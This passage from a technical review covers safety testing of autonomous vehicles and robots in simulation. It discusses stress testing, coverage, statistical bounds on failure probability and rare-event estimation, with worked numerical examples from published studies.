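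The network trained on the extra scenes rarely left the runway at the intersection, but it still strayed several metres from the centreline there. On the rest of the runway, it did worse than the other two new networks. Fremont and colleagues consider its 14% failure rate clearly too high for a safety-critical system, though TaxiNet is a prototype not intended for deployment.

Most of the improvement came from varied training images, and concentrating on known failures did not reliably help. The researchers took the network that met the specification in 82% of runs and trained it further with 20% more images. Adding images of ordinary random scenes raised the success rate to 85%. Adding images of failures found by the cross-entropy sampler left it at 82%, and adding only images of the intersection lowered it to 73%.

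### Searching for likely failures

The test with the lowest robustness may be one that no controller could pass, such as a pedestrian stepping out too late for any car to stop. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) presents a method of the same name that looks for the most likely failure instead. Lee and colleagues used it on prototypes of ACAS X, the family of aircraft collision-avoidance systems that includes ACAS Xu. A variant looks for cases in which a new version of a system fails and the old one doesn't.

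A simulator normally draws events such as pedestrians' movements and sensor errors at random. In adaptive stress testing, a reinforcement-learning program chooses them instead, and learns by trial and error which choices earn the highest reward. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) describes how the simulator outputs, after each step, how likely the program's choices were and whether a failure has occurred.

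*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) applied this method to a simulated car approaching a pedestrian crossing. If a run ends without a collision, the program loses 10,000 points, plus 1,000 for every metre between the car and the pedestrian, which pushes early attempts closer to a collision. At each time step it also loses log(1 + M) points, where M measures how far the pedestrian's acceleration and the sensor errors are from their expected values, relative to their usual variation. M is zero when the pedestrian walks straight on and the sensors make no errors.

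Koren and colleagues compared two learning methods for finding collisions in three situations. In all three, deep reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network to make the choices, found a more likely collision than Monte Carlo tree search, which explores a branching tree of possible choices. It also needed less than 0.2% as many simulator steps in two situations and 43% as many in the third.

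Only one of the three situations revealed a fault in the car. In that situation, the pedestrian kept walking, and the car hit them because it ignored anyone who had not yet stepped into the road. This collision carried a penalty of only 1.7 points. In the other two, a pedestrian turned towards the car, and Koren and colleagues blamed the pedestrian. To exclude such collisions from the search, an engineer needs a formal definition of when the car is at fault.

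The collision with the lowest total penalty is also not always the most probable, because log(1 + M) is only a proxy for probability. The pedestrian model is Gaussian, so the logarithm of a step's probability density falls with the square of M. One step with M = 10 adds a penalty of 2.4, while ten steps with M = 1 add 6.9 in total, even though the single violent movement is far less likely under the model than the ten slight ones.

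### Coverage-driven verification

A search can keep finding the same kind of failure while other situations remain untested. In coverage-driven verification, a method from chip testing, engineers use coverage counters to find these gaps, then write new constraints or tests to fill them. Araiza-Illan, Western and colleagues (2015), in *Model-Based, Coverage-Driven Verification and Validation of Code for Robots in Human-Robot Interactions*, applied the method to a robot at Bristol that hands objects to people. In their simulation, a test generator chooses the human's actions, and a driver turns them into movements and sensor readings. A checker monitors eleven assertions, and a coverage collector records which assertions, lines of code and combinations of human and robot actions the tests have reached.

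To receive an object, the person activates the robot, waits for it to hold the object out and signals that they are ready. The robot should let go only if its sensors show that the person is looking at the object, has a hand near it and is pulling on it. The researchers ran 100 tests with random human actions, and another 100 in which the person always began by activating the robot. Two assertions were never tested in either set. One requires the robot to let go when the sensors show all three conditions, and the other limits the speed of its hand if it hits the person.

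The researchers then built a simplified model of the handover and gave it to a model checker, a program that explores every state of a model. The checker produced example sequences for four of the requirements, and the researchers turned the human's part in each sequence into a test. These four tests triggered all eleven assertions. In one test, the robot's hand hit the person while moving faster than the permitted 250 millimetres per second.

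The four model-based tests still missed a fault that random testing had found. One assertion forbids the robot from closing its gripper when the person's hand is too near, and the robot violated it in two of the first 100 random tests. The four model-based tests also triggered this assertion, but the robot passed each time.

Goyal, Griggio and Tonetta (2025), in *System-level simulation-based verification of Autonomous Driving Systems with the VIVAS framework*, use a model checker to generate traffic scenarios. Their model contains the car under test in the middle lane of a motorway and two other cars that may change speed and lane but not crash. A grid of eight cells surrounds the test car. A scenario specifies the cells the two other cars occupy at one moment and at a later one, so there are 8⁴ = 4,096 possibilities, of which the researchers selected 144 as interesting. For each one, VIVAS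 has the model checker try to prove that the sequence can never happen, and the counterexample is a series of manoeuvres that makes it happen.

VIVAS translated each series into 12 runs in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, with four kinds of weather and three starting positions. This gave 1,728 runs for each of four AI driving agents. A monitor checked each run for a collision with a car in front, and also checked whether the planned scenario had really occurred:

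| Driving agent | Scenarios that occurred in at least one run (of 144) | Runs with a collision | Runs that did not reach the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interfuser | 90 | 253 | 229 |
| TF++ WP Ensemble | 86 | 228 | 230 |
| TCP | 64 | 19 | 1,020 |
| LAV | 35 | 222 | 743 |

Many scenarios never occurred because CARLA's cars and the driving agents behave differently from the simplified model. TCP had few collisions because it stopped whenever another car came alongside, which also kept it from reaching the goal in most runs. In one of Interfuser's crashes, the other two cars cut in from both sides on a rainy night, and the agent was still accelerating when the second car was already in its lane. The same manoeuvres caused no crash in the other three kinds of weather.

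### Does more coverage find more faults?

*Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car* (Hawkins and Alexander, 2019) compares two methods of detecting faults planted in the software of a simple simulated car, which had to find a target on a road map without an accident. The study defined situations by three distances, such as the one between the start and the target, and divided each into six levels, giving 216 categories. The coverage-guided method generated 20,000 random maps but simulated only those that filled an empty category. The comparison method simulated every map it generated until it had used the same amount of computing time.

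The coverage-guided tests filled about 80% of the categories and the random tests about 36%, but both methods found all seven planted faults. Each map revealed an average of 5.05 faults with coverage guidance and 4.50 without it. In another experiment, which varied the amount of testing, coverage explained only about 17% of the variation in how often runs exposed faults.

Hawkins and Alexander think the main reason is that the faults were too easy to find. The car's software was immature, and about a third of runs ended in an accident even without a planted fault. They therefore chose seven of their 20 prepared faults that stood out clearly from this background, and random testing found those easily. They expect coverage guidance to help more with mature software and with faults that need an unusual combination of conditions, which is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it. They also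 chose the three distances mostly because they were easy to implement, so different categories might have predicted faults better.

### Why neither result is a probability

A search changes how often each situation comes up. When Fremont and colleagues tested a retrained TaxiNet, the cross-entropy sampler learned to start 79% of runs between 1,400 and 1,600 metres along the runway, compared with 10% under the original program. A network that fails in 80% of runs from that stretch and 10% of runs from elsewhere would fail in 17% of runs under the original program but 65% under the learned one. An engineer can correct for this by giving each run a suitable weight, which is the idea behind importance sampling. The 55% figure for the first TaxiNet needs no such correction, because those tests were drawn at random from the original program.

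A coverage percentage depends on how researchers define the categories. If Hawkins and Alexander had divided each distance into ten levels, there would have been 1,000 categories, and the same roughly 170 maps could have filled at most 17% of them. Interfuser's 90 scenarios are 63% of the 144 that Goyal and colleagues selected, but 2% of the 4,096 possible ones. Each category also counts equally, whether drivers meet it every day or never. And passing one test does not mean the system would pass every other test in the same category, as the crash on the rainy night shows.

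Search is most useful while engineers can still change the system, because it gives them concrete failures to diagnose, such as the TaxiNet failure involving a shadow. Coverage is better for checking the tests themselves. The Bristol researchers found from their records that none of 200 tests had brought the robot to the point where it should let go of the object.

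## How many simulations support a probability claim?

To estimate a failure probability, an engineer has to stop steering the tests towards failures. In statistical model checking, a program draws test situations independently from one fixed scenario, simulates the system in each, and checks every trace against the specification. It then uses the number of failures to bound the true probability of failure, ignoring how close the passing runs came to failing. For the car and the pedestrian, the Scenic program supplies the scenes, and a monitor records a failure whenever the moving car comes within 2.5 metres of the pedestrian.

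Legay and Delahaye (2010), in *Statistical Model Checking*, treat each run as a trial with two possible outcomes, like the toss of a biased coin. The engineer only needs to be able to run the system, so the method also works on systems that are secret or far too large to analyse. The number of runs depends on the precision the engineer wants, not on the size of the system. For the same precision, a neural network with 138 million parameters needs no more runs than a thermostat, although each run takes longer. The monitor's verdict must be based on a finite trace, so a 30-second run shows only whether the car kept its distance for those 30 seconds.

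In *AS2FM*, Henkel, Lampacrescia and colleagues (2025) apply the method to robots that use ROS 2, a common software framework. Their tool translates models of the robot's components and surroundings into a form that a statistical model checker can sample. In a case study of a robot handling objects, it found problems in under a second on ordinary hardware. They warn that sampling can miss rare edge cases, but the engineer can calculate how rare a failure must be to escape notice.

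### No failures in n runs

If the car fails with probability p in each run, then n independent runs all pass with probability (1 − p)^n. For p = 0.001 and n = 1,000 this is 37%, so a car that fails once in a thousand runs will often get through a thousand tests. To reach 95% confidence, the engineer sets α = 0.05 and rules out every p that would have made a clean record less likely than α. The largest p that remains solves (1 − p)^n = α, which gives the zero-failure rule:

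p ≤ 1 − α^(1/n)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so at 95% confidence the bound is close to 3/n. The engineer can also turn the rule round and calculate how many clean runs a given claim needs:

| Failure probability at most | 95% confidence | 99% confidence | 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 | 688 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 6,905 |
| 1 in 1 million | 2,995,731 | 4,605,168 | 6,907,752 |

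The failure probability describes the car, while the confidence describes how often the procedure gives a correct bound. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9% slightly more than doubles the number of runs, but making the failure bound a thousand times lower requires a thousand times as many. At a minute per run, three million runs take one computer 5.7 years, or a thousand computers about two days. Variance-reduction methods can reduce the number of runs needed. The same arithmetic applies to miles driven without a failure.

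The bound can also be far above the true rate. One failure-free batch of 1.5 million random encounters in Bak and Tran's study would support a bound of two in a million, about 40 times the failure rate across all hundred batches.

In *SMC-ES*, Curcio, Mancini and Tronci (2026) used a test of this kind on 25 published controllers for simulated walking robots. To pass, a controller needed enough runs without a failure to show, at 99% confidence, that it reaches an unsafe state such as a fall in at most 1% of runs. Only six passed, and none of the four humanoid controllers did. But because a single failure fails the test, a controller that falls in 0.1% of runs, a tenth of the allowed rate, would still fail a 1,000-run test 63% of the time. The 19 rejections therefore don't show that those controllers fail in more than 1% of runs.

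### When some runs fail

If there are failures, the engineer can estimate p by the observed share of failed runs and put an interval around it. The simplest interval comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how often the observed share of failures in n runs is off by ε or more:

P(error ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

Setting the right-hand side equal to the allowed error probability δ and solving for n gives n = ln(2/δ)/(2ε²). For a margin of one percentage point at 95% confidence, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05. Since ln 40 is 3.689, the engineer needs 3.689/0.0002, or 18,445 runs. Because n is proportional to 1/ε², halving the margin quadruples the number of runs.

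This formula requires far more runs than necessary when failures are rare. Hoeffding's inequality applies to averages of any bounded quantity, so it doesn't take into account that a run can only pass or fail, or that results vary less when nearly all runs pass. Even if no run fails, its one-sided version needs about 1.5 million runs to support a claim that the failure probability is at most one in a thousand, compared with 2,995 under the zero-failure rule.

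The Clopper-Pearson interval uses the exact probability of each possible failure count. Its upper limit is the value of p at which the observed number of failures or fewer has probability δ/2, and its lower limit is the value at which that number or more has probability δ/2. Suppose 5 of 1,000 runs fail. At p = 1.16%, the probability of five or fewer failures is 2.5%, and at p = 0.16%, the probability of five or more is 2.5%. The 95% interval therefore runs from 0.16% to 1.16%, while Hoeffding's inequality gives 0 to 4.8%. If no run fails and the engineer needs only an upper limit, the calculation reduces to the zero-failure rule.

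Statisticians often call this interval "exact", a name that Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024), in *What Are the Odds?*, consider slightly misleading. Its coverage is the share of repeated experiments in which it contains the true value, and this is never below the stated confidence but often above it. They prove that the interval is widest when exactly half the runs fail, so an engineer can plan for that case. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, calculate that a margin of one percentage point at 95% confidence takes at most 9,701 runs, about half the 18,445 that Hoeffding's bound requires.

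### Sequential tests

All these calculations fix the number of runs in advance, even though the answer may be obvious much earlier. In the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, the results so far determine after each run whether to continue. *Statistical Verification of Quantitative Hyperproperties* (2026) describes it as the traditional choice of statistical model checkers for yes-or-no questions.

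The engineer chooses an acceptable failure rate, such as 1 in 2,000, and an unacceptable one, such as 1 in 1,000. Either verdict will do if the true rate lies between them, in the indifference region. The test keeps a running score. A clean run is slightly more likely at the acceptable rate, so it adds ln(0.9995/0.999), or about 0.0005. A failure is twice as likely at the unacceptable rate, so it subtracts ln 2, or about 0.69. If the engineer tolerates a 5% chance of each kind of wrong verdict, the test accepts the car when the score reaches ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 and rejects it at −2.94.

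With these settings, the test accepts the car after 5,885 clean runs, and each failure adds about 1,390 runs to that requirement. It rejects the car if five of the first thousand runs fail. The zero-failure rule would need only 2,995 clean runs to rule out the bad rate, but would reject a car with the good rate 78% of the time. A test with a fixed number of runs needs about 31,400 to keep both error rates at 5%, and accepts the car if at most 22 fail. By Wald's approximations, the sequential test needs about 17,000 runs on average for a car with the good rate and 14,000 for one with the bad rate. An individual test can take much longer, but it ends with probability 1.

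Wald's stopping thresholds are approximate and can let one kind of error slightly exceed its limit. Legay and Delahaye cite an example with limits of 20% and 10% on the two kinds of error, where the theory guarantees only that the rates are at most 22.2% and 12.5%. In 10,000 simulated repetitions, the rates were 17.5% and 8.2%, both within the original limits.

### Why stopping when the interval looks good is wrong

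An ordinary confidence interval is valid only if the number of runs doesn't depend on the results. Watching the interval as results come in and stopping once it is good enough therefore breaks the guarantee, though many engineers would prefer this simpler method.

Suppose an engineer plans 2,995 runs without a failure to show that a car's failure probability is below one in a thousand. One run fails. The Clopper-Pearson limit allows one failure in 4,742 runs, so she adds 1,747 more, and they all pass. Either plan alone would wrongly approve a car whose true failure probability is exactly one in a thousand about 5% of the time. Together they approve it 7.6% of the time, because a car that fails once in the first 2,995 runs can still pass the extended test. More extensions would raise the error further.

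Running simulations until the interval is narrow also tends to stop them when chance has produced too few failures, because pass-or-fail intervals are narrower when the observed failure rate is close to 0. In the extreme case, the textbook 95% interval, which adds and subtracts 1.96·√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n) from the observed rate p̂, has zero width when there are no failures. An engineer following it literally would stop after one clean run and report a failure probability of exactly 0. This interval is unreliable even when the number of runs is fixed. If the true rate is one in a thousand, 37% of experiments with 1,000 runs contain no failure, so the interval contains the true rate at most 63% of the time.

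Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026) show in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* that standard confidence intervals, including Hoeffding's and Clopper-Pearson's, are certain to exclude the true value eventually if an engineer keeps adding samples and recomputing the interval.

### What the tools do

Budde and colleagues surveyed the default methods of the statistical model checkers they knew of, as of late 2024. They call a method sound if its intervals contain the true probability at least as often as the stated confidence level, whatever that probability is. Of the eight tools that estimate probabilities from a fixed number of runs, five used a sound method, and three of those used Hoeffding's formula, which requires more runs than necessary. Of the ten that choose the number of runs themselves, two used a sound method, again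 Hoeffding's. Among the others, UPPAAL SMC recomputed a Clopper-Pearson interval after every run until it was narrow enough. SMC Storm, which Henkel and colleagues suggest for their robot models, used a rule that has held up in tests but lacks a full proof.

Budde and colleagues ran several methods 5,000 times on each of 44 benchmark problems, at a stated confidence of 95%. When simulation stopped once the interval looked narrow, the intervals contained the true value less than 95% of the time on 24 problems, and only 72.3% of the time on the worst. Intervals based on the normal distribution, with a fixed 1,000 runs, fell short of 95% on 31 problems, but their lowest coverage was 90.8%. These problems involve estimating averages, such as the expected cost of a run, so the figures don't carry over directly to failure probabilities.

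For probabilities, they recommend the Clopper-Pearson interval. An engineer who wants a given margin should calculate the worst-case number of runs beforehand and then carry out exactly that many. She can often reduce this number by splitting the work into two steps. She uses part of the allowed error for a small pilot experiment that gives a rough range for the probability p, and the rest for a main experiment planned for the worst case within that range.

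Users may not know that a tool's guarantee is faulty. *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models* (2026) warns against arbitrary stopping criteria and says the tool MultiVeStA gives results with explicit statistical guarantees. But the 2024 survey lists MultiVeStA among the tools that stopped once the interval was narrow enough. Unless its developers have changed this since, the stated confidence may be too high.

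### Intervals that allow continuous checking

A confidence sequence gives an interval after each run, with a 95% chance that all the intervals are correct. The engineer can therefore check the results as often as she likes and stop for any reason. With ordinary intervals, the 95% chance applies only to each check taken alone.

The engineer can get this stronger guarantee by dividing the allowed error among the checks. The first check might get 2.5%, the second 1.25%, and each later check half as much as the one before, so that the total never exceeds 5%. This is safe but requires more simulations than necessary, because it ignores the fact that successive checks share most of their data.

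Kueffner and colleagues get tighter results from a method that works like a series of bets. To test a candidate failure probability q, the engineer starts with one unit of money and, before each run, predicts a failure probability u. If the run fails, her money is multiplied by u/q. If it passes, it is multiplied by (1 − u)/(1 − q). When q is the true probability, the expected multiplier is

q · u/q + (1 − q) · (1 − u)/(1 − q) = u + (1 − u) = 1,

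so the game is fair whatever she predicts. By a theorem called Ville's inequality, the chance that her money ever reaches 20 units in a fair game is at most 1 in 20. If it does, she can reject q at 95% confidence, and the values she hasn't rejected form the confidence sequence.

For q = 0.001 and a constant prediction of one failure in 10,000, she reaches 20 units after 3,327 clean runs. Each failure cuts her money to a tenth, and she needs about 2,560 more clean runs to recover. If she predicts that failures never happen, she needs only 2,995 clean runs, as under the zero-failure rule, but a single failure leaves her with nothing. Checking after every run can therefore require few extra runs if her predictions are good. With an automatic method that starts by treating all failure rates as equally plausible and updates its predictions from the results, she would need about 12,400 clean runs.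 Kueffner and colleagues include a method of this kind but note that prior knowledge can improve it.

Their own experiments addressed a different task, estimating the best achievable probability of reaching a goal in a Markov decision process whose probabilities were unknown. In such a process, an agent chooses actions and chance determines what follows. Their implementation needed about 50 times fewer samples on average than the only earlier method they consider sound. Much of that gap came from weaknesses in the earlier method. A version of it with Clopper-Pearson intervals and a better checking schedule needed about six times as many samples as the best method on each model. Someone who only counts failed runs and already uses Clopper-Pearson shouldn't expect a fifty-fold reduction in samples.

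### What the formulas assume

The formulas require independent draws. If an engineer draws ten road maps at random and runs 300 tests on each without a failure, she has 3,000 clean runs. But if the map alone determines whether the car fails, she has made only ten independent draws, which support an upper bound of 26% on the failure probability instead of 0.1%.

The system must also stay the same throughout testing. If engineers repair a fault after 2,000 runs, the count restarts from zero because those runs tested a different version of the car. Testing many candidates also raises the chance that an unsafe one will pass. Curcio and colleagues train their own controllers in a loop that tests a candidate, learns from its failures and tests the next, until one passes. Their proof allows a 1% chance of error for each candidate. If 20 unsafe candidates each had a 1% chance of passing, the chance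 that at least one passed would be 18%. In practice the risk is smaller, because a pass takes well over 1,000 consecutive clean runs. A controller that fails more than 1% of the time has less than a 1 in 23,000 chance of completing 1,000 clean runs, so the loop could try about 230 candidates before the total risk reached 1%.

The same applies to someone who checks many requirements at once and wants all the bounds to be correct. With 20 requirements, she can allow an error of 0.25% for each instead of 5%. This raises the number of clean runs needed for a bound of one in a thousand from 2,995 to 5,989, and the same runs can be used for all 20. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) divides the allowed error the same way among many Clopper-Pearson intervals for a vision system's mistakes.

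The bound depends on how well the monitor detects failures. If it misses one in ten at random, a bound of 0.1% on recorded failures rises only to 0.11% for all failures. If it never detects a certain kind of failure, perhaps because the formula covers pedestrians but not cyclists, no number of runs can bound how often that kind occurs.

Finally, the engineer has to know which distribution the tests came from. Legay and Delahaye warn that the method doesn't work for models that leave some choices without probabilities, as an OpenSCENARIO file does when it gives only a range for the pedestrian's speed. Even when the distribution is fully specified, the result holds only for that distribution. Suppose a car fails only when a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van, and then in 5% of cases. If the Scenic program puts such a pedestrian in 1% of its scenes, the car fails in 0.05% of runs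 and, given enough tests, will probably meet a limit of 0.1%. On a delivery route where such pedestrians appear in 10% of scenes, the same car would fail in 0.5%, which is above the limit.

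## How are very rare failures estimated?

If a car fails once in a million runs, an engineer who wants to estimate that rate to within about 10% has to simulate it roughly 100 million times. With n independent runs, the estimate of a failure probability p has a relative standard error (its typical error divided by the true value) of

√((1 − p)/(np)).

For small p, the relative error is close to 1 divided by the square root of the number of failures. An error of 10% takes about 100 failures, or 100 million runs if one run in a million fails. At a minute per run, that would take a thousand computers ten weeks. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) gives the general rule that estimating a probability of 10⁻ʳ takes about 10ʳ⁺² runs. The zero-failure rule would need only three million runs without a failure, but it gives an upper limit on the probability, not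 an estimate.

Importance sampling and multilevel splitting reduce this cost. Both make failures more common in the simulator and then correct for having done so.

### Importance sampling

The engineer draws tests from a new distribution g, which contains more dangerous situations than the original distribution f. She then gives each failure a weight, the likelihood ratio f(x)/g(x), which measures how much more or less often test x would have come up originally. The estimate is the sum of the weights of the failed runs, divided by the number of all runs:

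p̂ = (1/n) Σ [run i fails] · f(xᵢ)/g(xᵢ)

Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van in one scene in 10,000, and the car fails in 1% of those scenes and never in any others. The overall failure probability is then one in a million. An engineer changes the simulation so that the pedestrian appears in half the scenes, and gives each of those scenes a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002 to correct for the change. In 20,000 runs, she can expect about 10,000 scenes with the pedestrian and 100 failures, so the estimate is 100 × 0.0002/20,000, or one in a million. Its relative standard error is about 10%, which would take 100 million runs to achieve with the original simulation.

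In this example she knew where the danger was. Usually a program has to learn a good distribution from earlier runs, often by the cross-entropy method. The ideal distribution would produce only failures, in their original proportions. Every weight would then equal p, and a single run would give p exactly, but constructing this distribution requires already knowing p.

### Multilevel splitting

Splitting, which Corso and colleagues trace back to Kahn and Harris in 1951, keeps the original distribution and divides the path to failure into steps. For the pedestrian, the engineer picks a series of shrinking distances d₁, d₂ and so on, ending at 2.5 metres. A run that comes within 2.5 metres must also have come within every larger distance, so

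P(closer than 2.5 m) = P(closer than d₁) × P(closer than d₂, given closer than d₁) × …

Suppose there are six levels, and a tenth of the runs that reach one level also reach the next. The engineer starts 1,000 runs, and about 100 come within d₁. She copies these runs from the moment they crossed d₁ until she has 1,000 again, and continues each copy with new random events. About 100 of those come within d₂, and so on. Multiplying the six fractions gives 0.1⁶, or one in a million, after about 6,000 runs, many of them partial. If the stages were independent, the relative standard error would be √(6 × 0.9/(0.1 × 1,000)), or 23%, and reducing it to 10% would take about 32,000 runs in total. The real error is larger because copies of the same run share the same early events.

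Innes and Ramamoorthy (2024), in *Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations*, used the robustness of a temporal-logic formula as the distance to failure. Their simulated car had four seconds to change lanes around an obstacle while two other vehicles merged. The only randomness came from a model of the errors that a real lidar detector makes. They started with 250 runs, replaced the 25 safest at each stage, and compared the results with 100,000 plain runs:

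| Traffic rule | Violation probability, 100,000 plain runs | Splitting | Learned importance sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance | 9.1 × 10⁻³ | 8.8 × 10⁻³ | 7.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Don't brake unnecessarily | 2.0 × 10⁻³ | 1.5 × 10⁻³ | 7.6 × 10⁻²² |
| Don't hold up traffic | 3.6 × 10⁻³ | 4.7 × 10⁻³ | 4.4 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| Don't drive faster than traffic on the left | 4.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 0 |

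Splitting came close to the reference values for the first three rules, whose violations are not very rare. For the fourth, its estimates were about seven times too high on average and varied widely between repetitions, though the reference value is also uncertain because it rests on about five violations. Importance sampling with a learned distribution failed badly. For the third rule, the sampler produced more and more violations during training, while its estimate of their probability fell. Innes and Ramamoorthy infer that it had concentrated on a small set of very unlikely violations and undersampled the common ones.

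Splitting also needs a simulator that can restart in the middle of a run, and a measure that shrinks gradually as failure approaches. If a detector suddenly stops detecting a pedestrian, there may be no intermediate levels from which to restart.

### Experiments with driving systems

O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, applied importance sampling to complete driving systems on a simulated 2-kilometre stretch of Interstate 80 in California. Neural networks trained on recordings of real traffic drove the five other cars. The cross-entropy method could change the cars' starting positions, angles and speeds, as well as 404 network weights that determined how the other drivers behaved. A run counted as dangerous if the time to collision fell below a threshold. Under the learned distribution, the other cars boxed in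 the test car, and those behind it were 20% faster.

Importance sampling produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous runs as plain sampling. For a car that drove by lidar, O'Kelly and colleagues checked its estimates against 1.3 million plain runs. At the strictest threshold, those plain runs gave a rate of 12.4 dangerous runs per million, with a standard error of 3.1. Importance sampling with 100,000 runs gave 19.8 per million, with a standard error of 8.9, and the same number of plain runs gave 20, with a standard error of 14.1. The reduction in standard error is modest, and the comparison leaves out the 500,000 runs used to learn the distribution. At a looser threshold, the importance-sampling estimate was 19% below the estimate from the 1.3 million plain runs, a gap of about 2.5 standard errors.

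For a second car, which also used camera images, importance sampling gave lower estimates than plain sampling at all four thresholds, once by more than half. These comparisons aren't independent, and there was no larger set of plain runs to show which method was closer. But a sampler that misses some of the failures would tend to give low estimates. Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019), in *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, later used adaptive importance sampling to test OpenPilot, a commercial driving system from Comma AI.

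Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, achieved far larger speed-ups. The weight of a run is the product of one ratio for each time step, and over hundreds of steps such products vary wildly. They kept most of the ratios at 1 by letting the surrounding cars drive normally nearly all the time. At selected moments, a neural network sets the probability that one of these cars makes a dangerous manoeuvre. Ordinary reinforcement learning couldn't train this network because crashes are too rare to provide a useful signal, so they removed the time steps when no crash was near, over 99% of the total, and trained on the rest.

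Their basic test was a 400-metre drive on a two-lane highway, and they wanted a 90% confidence interval of plus or minus 30%. Plain sampling needs 190 million drives for this, while their method needed 91,000 on average, about 2,100 times fewer. On a simulated German roundabout, it needed about 2,400 times fewer. To check for bias, they ran 234 million plain drives and found that the weighted crash rates agreed with the plain ones within the precision of the experiment. But at the measured rate of 1.58 crashes per ten million drives, the plain runs contained only about 37 crashes, so a sampler that missed a fifth of all crashes would probably have passed the check.

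Feng and colleagues also drove a real car, a Lincoln running the open-source driving software Autoware, on two test tracks and surrounded it with virtual traffic. They reached the same precision after 156 and 117 drives, where, by calculation, plain sampling would take more than 20 million. Nobody could run that many drives on a track, so the track estimates have not been checked against plain sampling.

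Members of the same group have since turned the approach into a proposed independent safety test. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines importance sampling with a test similar to a driving-licence exam. *Part II*, also from 2026, reports that a newer version, Autoware.Universe, showed 6 of 14 basic driving competencies and crashed 3.01 times per thousand miles, about 1,000 times the average human rate. A system that crashes about every 330 miles hardly needs rare-event methods, because about 33,000 miles of ordinary simulated driving would contain 100 crashes. The methods become necessary for cars about as safe as human drivers, because at the human rate that Feng and colleagues cite, 1.9 crashes per million miles, 100 crashes would take about 53 million miles.

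### Missed failure modes

The weights correct for how often the sampler draws each kind of test, but only for the kinds it draws. In theory, the importance-sampling estimate is unbiased, meaning its errors average out over many repetitions of the experiment, as long as every test that could fail has some chance of being drawn. But an engineer usually runs the experiment only once, and a single estimate can still be wrong.

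Suppose the car in the van example has a second fault, perhaps overlooking cyclists in low sun, that makes it fail in one in a million ordinary scenes. The true failure probability is now two in a million. Half of the engineer's 20,000 runs are ordinary scenes, so she has about a 1% chance of seeing the second fault. In 99 experiments out of 100, she sees only van failures, estimates one in a million, and reports a standard error of 10%. In the remaining experiment, a cyclist failure appears with a weight of 2 and raises the estimate to about 100 in a million. The average over all experiments is correct, but nearly every experiment gives about half the true value, and the engineer cannot detect the error from her data.

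*Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2020) proves a version of this for a standard normal variable X with failures in both tails. If failure means X is above 4.75 or below −4.75, each tail has a probability of about one in a million. A sampler centred on 4.75 finds the upper tail easily but reaches the lower one only about once in 10²¹ draws, so its estimate settles on half the true value, while the error computed from the data looks acceptable. In a two-dimensional experiment with two failure regions, a cross-entropy sampler limited to one centre gave estimates about 50% too low, although its reported relative error was mostly below 5%. A sampler with two centres performed well, and splitting gave estimates 30% to 40% too low.

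Engineers rarely know how many centres they need. In *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025), one example had three failure regions. The sampler seldom drew points far from the failures it had already found, so it missed the third region and its estimate was too low. The researchers could tell because they had 100 million plain samples for comparison, which take little computation for a mathematical formula but a lot for a driving simulator. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls the problem of missed regions under-coverage.

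In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) found a related problem when they tested the software of a commercial self-driving truck. In the test, another vehicle cut in while random errors distorted the truck's estimate of its position. The first 2,000 plain runs produced no collisions. Adaptive stress testing caused collisions in 95% of 300 runs, but tended to settle on a single pattern of errors. A method that trains a generative model on the least safe runs caused only nine collisions in 300 runs, but they were more varied and far more probable under the error model. So the sampler that found the most failures would have been a poor basis for estimating the collision probability. Warner and colleagues didn't attempt an estimate, and the 2,000 plain runs show only that the probability in this situation is below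 about 0.15%.

The test for Autoware could miss failures in a similar way. According to an earlier version of the study, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), the sampler identifies dangerous manoeuvres using a model of human driving in place of the car. It therefore concentrates on situations that are hard for people. But Liu and colleagues cite a finding that over 90% of crashes involving autonomous vehicles happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. If a car fails where a human driver would not, nothing in that model would lead the sampler to make the situation more frequent.

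### Certified upper bounds

Without assumptions about where failures lie, importance sampling can certify little more than plain sampling can. In the van example, the engineer has about 10,000 failure-free runs of ordinary scenes. By the zero-failure rule, these give an upper bound of about 0.03% on the failure probability there, which is 300 times her estimate of one in a million. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an estimator with a guarantee for a finite number of runs, and notes that Hoeffding's inequality also covers weighted results. But the inequality requires a limit on how large a weighted result can be. With this example's limit of 2, it gives an upper bound of 1.7% after 20,000 runs, which is weaker than the 0.03% bound from plain sampling.

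Arief and colleagues get much tighter bounds by assuming that danger increases only in known directions. If a test fails, every test at least as extreme in all its inputs must fail too, a property they call orthogonal monotonicity. Suppose the inputs are how hard the car ahead brakes and how wet the road is. If the test car stops in time on a wet road behind a hard-braking car, it must also stop on a drier road behind one that brakes more gently. Each passed test therefore shows that the car would also pass a whole rectangle of milder tests. All failures lie outside these rectangles, so the probability of landing outside them is an upper bound on the failure probability.

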